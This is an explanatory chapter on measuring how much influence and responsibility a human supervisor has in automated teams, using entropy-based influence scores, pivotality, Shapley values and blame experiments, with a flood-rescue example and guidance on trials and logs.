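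The clinicians' experience suggests a version that takes less time. They formed their opinions while the information was still coming in, and the recommendation arrived later as a second opinion. This didn't slow them down, but many had moved on before it appeared. For decisions the supervisor can still reverse, the flood software could let her act as soon as she is ready and interrupt her afterwards only if it disagrees.

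Adaptive automation takes over more work when the operator is struggling and gives it back when she isn't. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested this in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Operators identified targets from aircraft, planned routes for ground vehicles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. One group did everything by hand, and a second had software that always identified the targets. A third group had the same software, but it switched on only when the operator began to miss changes on the map.

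Both adaptive and constant automation improved operators' awareness and lowered their workload compared with manual control, but adaptive automation lowered workload further and did more to help them notice changes. Switching it on takes none of the operator's time, but it needs a reliable sign that she is overloaded. It also gives the software more to do just when she is least able to check it, so in the flood it should take over only tasks that can't hurt anyone.

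The experiment tested taking work away from a busy operator. Keeping a supervisor alert and skilled over a long, quiet day would depend more on giving work back to her. When no requests are waiting, the software could let her choose the drones for one bank of the river, then take the job back when a third request comes in. The screen should always show clearly who is choosing, and the software should never switch while she is halfway through a decision.

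## Measuring how much influence the supervisor really had

A list of approvals doesn't show whether a flood supervisor who approved 60 recommendations in a shift judged all of them or none. An organisation that holds her responsible for the results needs a way to tell how much she changed them. Douer and Meyer propose a numerical measure based on how well an observer who knew only the automation's output could predict the outcome. If the observer could always predict it, the supervisor added nothing of her own.

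### Entropy and the influence score

The number uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an outcome Z whose possible results have probabilities *p*,

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a truck enters a lane 95% of the time, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because anyone who guesses that it will enter is nearly always right. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

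H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once somebody knows Y, the automation's output. Douer and Meyer measure a person's causal responsibility as the remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

influence score = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Suppose an aid labels lanes "safe" or "unsafe" equally often, and the supervisor follows it 95% of the time whichever label it gives. Trucks then enter half the lanes, so H(Z) is one bit. For an observer who knows the label, the remaining uncertainty is

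−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

Her score is therefore about 0.29. If she follows the aid 80% of the time, it is about 0.72. The score rises much faster than the share of recommendations she overrides, so a score of 0.72 does not mean she made 72% of the decisions.

In the full version, Y includes everything the automation contributed: its measurements, its analysis and the action it chose.

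### A final word with little influence

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an automated weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. A human operator also observes each object and can always overrule the weapon. The calculation assumes the operator is rational, knows how good the automation is and makes the best use of both sources of information.

The operator's score depends mainly on how well the operator and the automation can each tell the two kinds of object apart. The score falls below 20% when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. A rational operator in that position mostly agrees with the automation, so having the final word changes little. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

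The operator has more influence when the machine's designers had different priorities from the operator's. In one calculation, the automation was three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's influence score was below 10% when the designers and the operator weighed mistakes similarly, but 40% to 50% when the machine's and the operator's thresholds for calling something a target differed more than tenfold. The operator relies less on even a very accurate machine if it too readily makes the mistakes the operator most wants to avoid.

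In the flood team, a supervisor who sees only the photograph that the aid has already analysed can rarely improve on its advice about a lane. If she can ask a searcher standing at the far end of the lane, she has information that the aid lacks.

The model also gives in-the-loop and on-the-loop control the same score in this example, because it leaves out time. That is a serious omission for the flood team, because the two kinds of control differ most when the supervisor is too busy to answer.

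### Predicted, measured and felt influence

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors and judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A red or green square showed how an aid had classified the item. Each student judged 100 items with each of two aids, and the first 50 with each aid were practice.

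The researchers controlled how accurate each judge, human or machine, could be. A "weak" judge could get about 69% of items right alone, and a "strong" one about 87%. Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | Aid | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
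| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

In a second experiment, 30 weak judges used two strong aids. With the aid that matched their priorities, their measured score was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other aid missed almost no defects but flagged 65% of the good items. As predicted, the judges relied on it less, and their score rose to 85%, above the predicted 73%.

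Across the six group averages, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured scores and 0.94 between measured and felt scores. These figures overstate the model's accuracy, because averages can rise and fall together even when some predictions are badly wrong. The largest errors came when a weak judge worked with a strong aid, a combination that better automation will make more common.

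Weak judges with a strong aid also did worse than the aid would have done alone. They overrated their own ability and overruled the aid too often, so they had more influence than they should have.

People's sense of responsibility depended more on how good the aid seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. A supervisor with an impressive aid may therefore feel she contributes less than she does. Asking her how much influence she had is useful but can't replace measuring it.

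### Influence, competence and blame

The score measures how unpredictable the supervisor makes the outcome, whether or not she improves it. Suppose an aid gives 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two supervisors each override 20. One overrides mainly the wrong ones, while the other chooses which to override at random.

| | Wrong advice overridden | Good advice overridden | Mistakes left | Influence score |
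|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Careful supervisor | 16 of 20 | 4 of 180 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Random supervisor | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 36 | 0.47 |

Both supervisors get the same score, even though one removes more than half of the mistakes and the other nearly doubles them. This assumes that the aid says "safe" and "unsafe" equally often and that each supervisor overrides one label as often as the other. A supervisor who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 1. One who always did the opposite of what the aid recommended would score 0, because the aid's output would still predict every outcome.

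The score can also understate the influence of a supervisor who rarely intervenes, because entropy depends on how often outcomes differ, not on how much they matter. Suppose an aid labels 500 lanes safe and 500 unsafe, and the supervisor follows it every time except once, when she stops a truck that would have killed a searcher. Her score would be about 0.01.

The score can also be high when the supervisor almost never overrides the aid. If an aid recommends "go" every time and the supervisor refuses once in 1,000 cases, her score is 1, because the aid's constant output can't be used to predict which case she will refuse. A team should never publish the score without the number of overrides and their results.

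Douer and Meyer point out that the measure assumes stable conditions. A supervisor who learns in the morning and tires by evening has no single score, though a team can calculate one for each period. The formula also compares one person with one automated system, but the flood team's supervisor, deputy, coordinator and searchers can all affect the outcome. Treating them as one person would hide whose actions changed it.

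How much influence a supervisor had doesn't settle whether they are to blame. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had almost no effect on the outcome because she wasn't watching, and her inattention was a reason to blame her. A person can also have a great deal of influence, make a sensible choice and still be unlucky.

### Judging a single decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk system, and the chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use the case to ask whether ignoring a warning is always a fault when so many warnings are false.

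Entropy can't measure a person's influence on a past decision, because it needs the probabilities of many outcomes and a single event supplies only one outcome. Douer and Meyer instead ask how much of the relevant information came from the person, and how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew at the time.

Their numerical example can be applied to the flood. Suppose one picture in five shows somebody in the water, and the aid flags a picture. Given the flag alone, the probability that somebody is there is 72%. The supervisor looks at the picture and sees what seems very clearly to be a branch. Given only what she sees, the probability is 1%. Given both, it is 8%.

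The combined estimate is much closer to hers than to the aid's. By Douer and Meyer's formula, which compares these two distances, she contributed 79% of the information. In their example, dismissing the flag has an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it has an expected value of −8.4, so dismissing it was reasonable, even though this was one of the 8% of such decisions that turn out to be wrong.

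The reasonableness score depends on the units used to count gains and losses, because it compares the expected values of the actions exponentially. In one case the second-best action scores 78%, but it would score about 9% if an investigator counted the same gains and losses in units a tenth of the size. It is safer to report the expected values themselves and say who decided what a missed person or a wasted flight was worth.

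### When several agents contribute

The *pivotality* measure divides causal responsibility for one event among several agents. As Douer and Meyer describe it, an agent's score is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the agent's own choice decisive. Suppose a truck may enter a lane if any one of three people approves, and all three do. For the supervisor's approval to be decisive, the other two would have had to refuse, so N is 2 and her score is 1/3. If she alone had approved, her score would be 1.

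Scores need not add up to 1. If ten people could each have stopped drone 5 and none did, all ten score 1, because any one of them would have changed the outcome by acting. Adding more people with stop buttons doesn't lower anyone's score, though it may well make each person feel less duty to act.

In the Austin incident, a Waymo car sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. If a "Yes" would have kept the car where it was, the assistant's answer was decisive and the assistant scores 1. The car's software also scores 1 if it could have kept the car there despite the "No".

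The scores change if the outcome is that *some* vehicle passed the bus. The NTSB counted six vehicles in all, so five others would have had to stay stopped before the assistant's answer could determine whether any vehicle passed. The score therefore falls to 1/6. If the car directly behind would also have stayed stopped, only four other changes are needed, and the score is 1/5.

These numbers don't account for what the assistant could see, how clear the question was, or who decided that the car should drive on after a "No". They are also the same for an honest mistake and a careless one. Pivotality identifies which choices mattered for a chosen outcome, but an investigator still has to find out why people made them.

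The calculation also assumes that a different choice would certainly have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows for chance. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop 20% of the time and car 2 60% of the time.

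| What the cars do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 100% |
| Only car 2 brakes | 60% |
| Only car 1 brakes | 20% |
| Both brake | 12% |

Mu and Najib calculate how much each car's failure to brake raises the risk, first when the other car brakes and then when it doesn't, and take the average. This average is the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a joint result among the members of a group:

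car 1: ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64

car 2: ½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24

The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk both cars would have faced even if they had done their best, and it is assigned to nobody. Car 1 has the larger share because its braking was more likely to work.

This is a sensible way to treat a supervisor whose stop button works only some of the time. But it also gives an agent a smaller share when the agent is less capable. If car 2's owner had fitted worn tyres, the car's share would fall, and the owner would receive none of the difference unless the model included the owner as an agent. An analysis of the flood should therefore include whoever chose the twenty-second countdown as an agent. Mu and Najib do not present their method as a theory of moral responsibility.

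*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the effect an action has through agents' later choices from the effect it has through the surroundings. For example, approving truck 2's route could delay a rescue because a searcher changed his path to avoid the truck, or because the truck blocked the lane. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) considers how much a group of agents moving through a shared space limits what others can do. That idea would suit a street where several stopped robotaxis trap one another.

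These methods can help organise an inquiry, but an exact share of responsibility can give false confidence. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested definitions of a cause on a card game played by software. Correcting for problems in a standard definition changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on how the method divided responsibility. An investigator should try more than one definition and report which conclusions hold under all of them.

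### How observers divide the blame

People judging an accident rarely calculate anything, and several experiments suggest that they tend to blame the human in a mixed team. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 296 to 602 participants each. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake.

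On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. In one such comparison, they gave themselves about 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. The answers best fit the explanation that people saw the AI as having less freedom to choose. The four studies were not preregistered and all used the same kind of workplace, so they are weaker evidence about emergencies.

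How observers assign blame also depends on whom they are allowed to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 199 people, acting as jurors, read about harms involving generative AI. At first, participants could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

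The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Participants often gave some or all of the AI's share to the user or the victim, rather than giving it all to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. After the flood, people could similarly shift the planning software's share to the supervisor, or to the injured searcher for failing to call in.

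The tendency to blame people isn't universal. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which an automated driver received less blame when both it and a human had made errors, and another in which automated drivers received more blame in every situation tested. Blame also seems to depend on who carried out the harmful act. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94 out of 100 and the AI's at 25.

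People may also judge someone else's responsibility differently from their own. The students who inspected rectangles rated the two much alike once the researchers put the ratings on a common scale. But *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a short account of the same model, reports that people systematically hold someone else more responsible than themselves in the same situation.

Expected blame can change what a supervisor does. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), US experiments suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice.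 *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) raises the similar worry that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistake, so that the machine takes the blame. In both cases, fear of blame gives people a reason to use less of their influence.

Blame is therefore a poor guide to influence. Porter and colleagues point out that the nearest operator, including a remote one, is often not the most culpable person. A panel reviewing the flood should agree on what each person could see and change before it discusses fault.

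### A trial that measures influence

The most direct test is to compare what happens with the supervisor and without her. For the flood team, this takes six steps.

1. *Choose the outcomes.* Before the trial, the team writes down what it will count, such as people found, minutes of delay and trucks that come too close to someone on foot. The number of interventions isn't enough. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, list how often an operator intervenes among the many measures that researchers use, and report that the field has not agreed on a standard set. The random supervisor above intervenes as often as the careful one.

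2. *Plant wrong recommendations of two kinds.* Some should contain an error that the supervisor could find, such as a route through water that shows on a live camera. Others should contain an error that nothing available to her could reveal. If she rejects both kinds equally often, she is probably guessing or distrusts everything. Correct recommendations must be mixed in, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

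3. *Stage failures that overlap.* A truck can stop, a drone can lose its link and a robot can ask for help within ten seconds of one another. A supervisor who handles each problem well on its own may have no influence over the third one in a group.

4. *Make some agents go silent.* One searcher should stop answering. One drone should keep reporting "normal" while its position stays frozen, since that kind of silence is harder to notice. Nobody should face real danger, and the safety officer should know the script and be able to stop the trial.

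5. *Run the same scenarios without her.* This needs two comparisons. In one, every recommendation gets an immediate yes. In the other, nobody answers, so drone 5 leaves and truck 2 waits. Comparing her only with silence would give her credit for every truck that moved, even if she approved each route without looking. Software can run both comparisons in simulation, but the team should use several supervisors, because one person's results may reflect only that person.

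6. *Separate missed chances from missing ones.* For each planted problem, the team records when the supervisor could first have seen it, when she responded and when it became too late to change the result.

Suppose the team plants 20 findable errors, five of which become visible only after the countdown has ended. The supervisor catches 12 of the other 15. Her success rate is 80%, but the arrangement's is 12 out of 20, or 60%. More training might help her catch the three she missed, but only a longer countdown or a better screen can help with the five that appeared too late.

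A small trial can make a supervisor look better than she is. If she catches all ten errors, her true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, because someone who misses 26% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Catching 60 out of 60 would lower that upper limit to about 5%. Both figures assume that the errors are equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't make her more alert to the next.

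The team can also calculate the influence score from a trial, but shouldn't assume the score applies to ordinary work. A supervisor who sees an aid make 20 planted errors in an afternoon will learn to override it more often. The share of each kind of error that she catches is more useful, though it will probably also be lower on days when errors are rare.

### The logs an investigator needs

Nobody can rerun the events that led to a real accident, so the records have to show what choices the supervisor had. The entries below are for drone 5, and their times are invented.

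| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as it appeared, with the age of each item | "Drone 5: sector 9 to sector 14"; no mention of the school | What she could have known |
| When the message arrived, when she opened it and when the countdown ended | 14:20:12; never opened; 14:20:32 | Whether she had time |
| Other demands on her | Radio call from 14:20:08 to 14:20:40; truck 2 waiting | What she was doing instead |
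| Her controls and authority | Stop button working; authority over all drones | Whether she could have acted |
| The last moment for a useful change | 14:21:05, after which drone 5 could not get back to the school by 14:22 | Whether a late order would have helped |
| The aid's inputs, output, settings and software version | Gap in coverage; drone 5 chosen; version 3.2 | Why it made that choice, and what it would have done with another answer |
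| What the machine did with her answer | No answer; default action taken | Whether her answer could change anything |
| Earlier decisions, with names | Who chose twenty seconds, and who accepted it | Who else had influence |

All the devices need synchronized clocks. If the radio log's clock is 15 seconds fast, the supervisor appears to have been free for more than half of the countdown. The log should also keep the recommendations she rejected and the alerts the aid suppressed, because otherwise it records only the alerts that were shown and the actions that were taken.

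A copy of the screen is much more useful than a recording of button presses. In the Austin incident, the NTSB could cite the car's question, the assistant's reply and video of the surrounding vehicles from the bus's exterior cameras. This evidence shows what happened in the street, but to judge the assistant's part, an investigator also needs the picture the assistant saw, how long it was on the screen, which other requests were waiting, and what the car's own sensors had detected. The company's record of how it chose the question's wording matters too.

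Someone outside the operation should hold a copy of the records that the operator can't edit, since the company, the supplier and the supervisor may all have something to lose. The supervisor should be able to see the records of her own decisions and add an explanation while she still remembers them.

Even with complete logs, people still have to decide who is accountable. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which discusses people who work with AI, argues that a trace of who contributed what is evidence for that decision but can't settle it. The flood log can show that the supervisor never opened the message about drone 5 and was calling a missing man at the time. Whether she should have ended the call to read it depends on her duties and on what the team had told her to put first.
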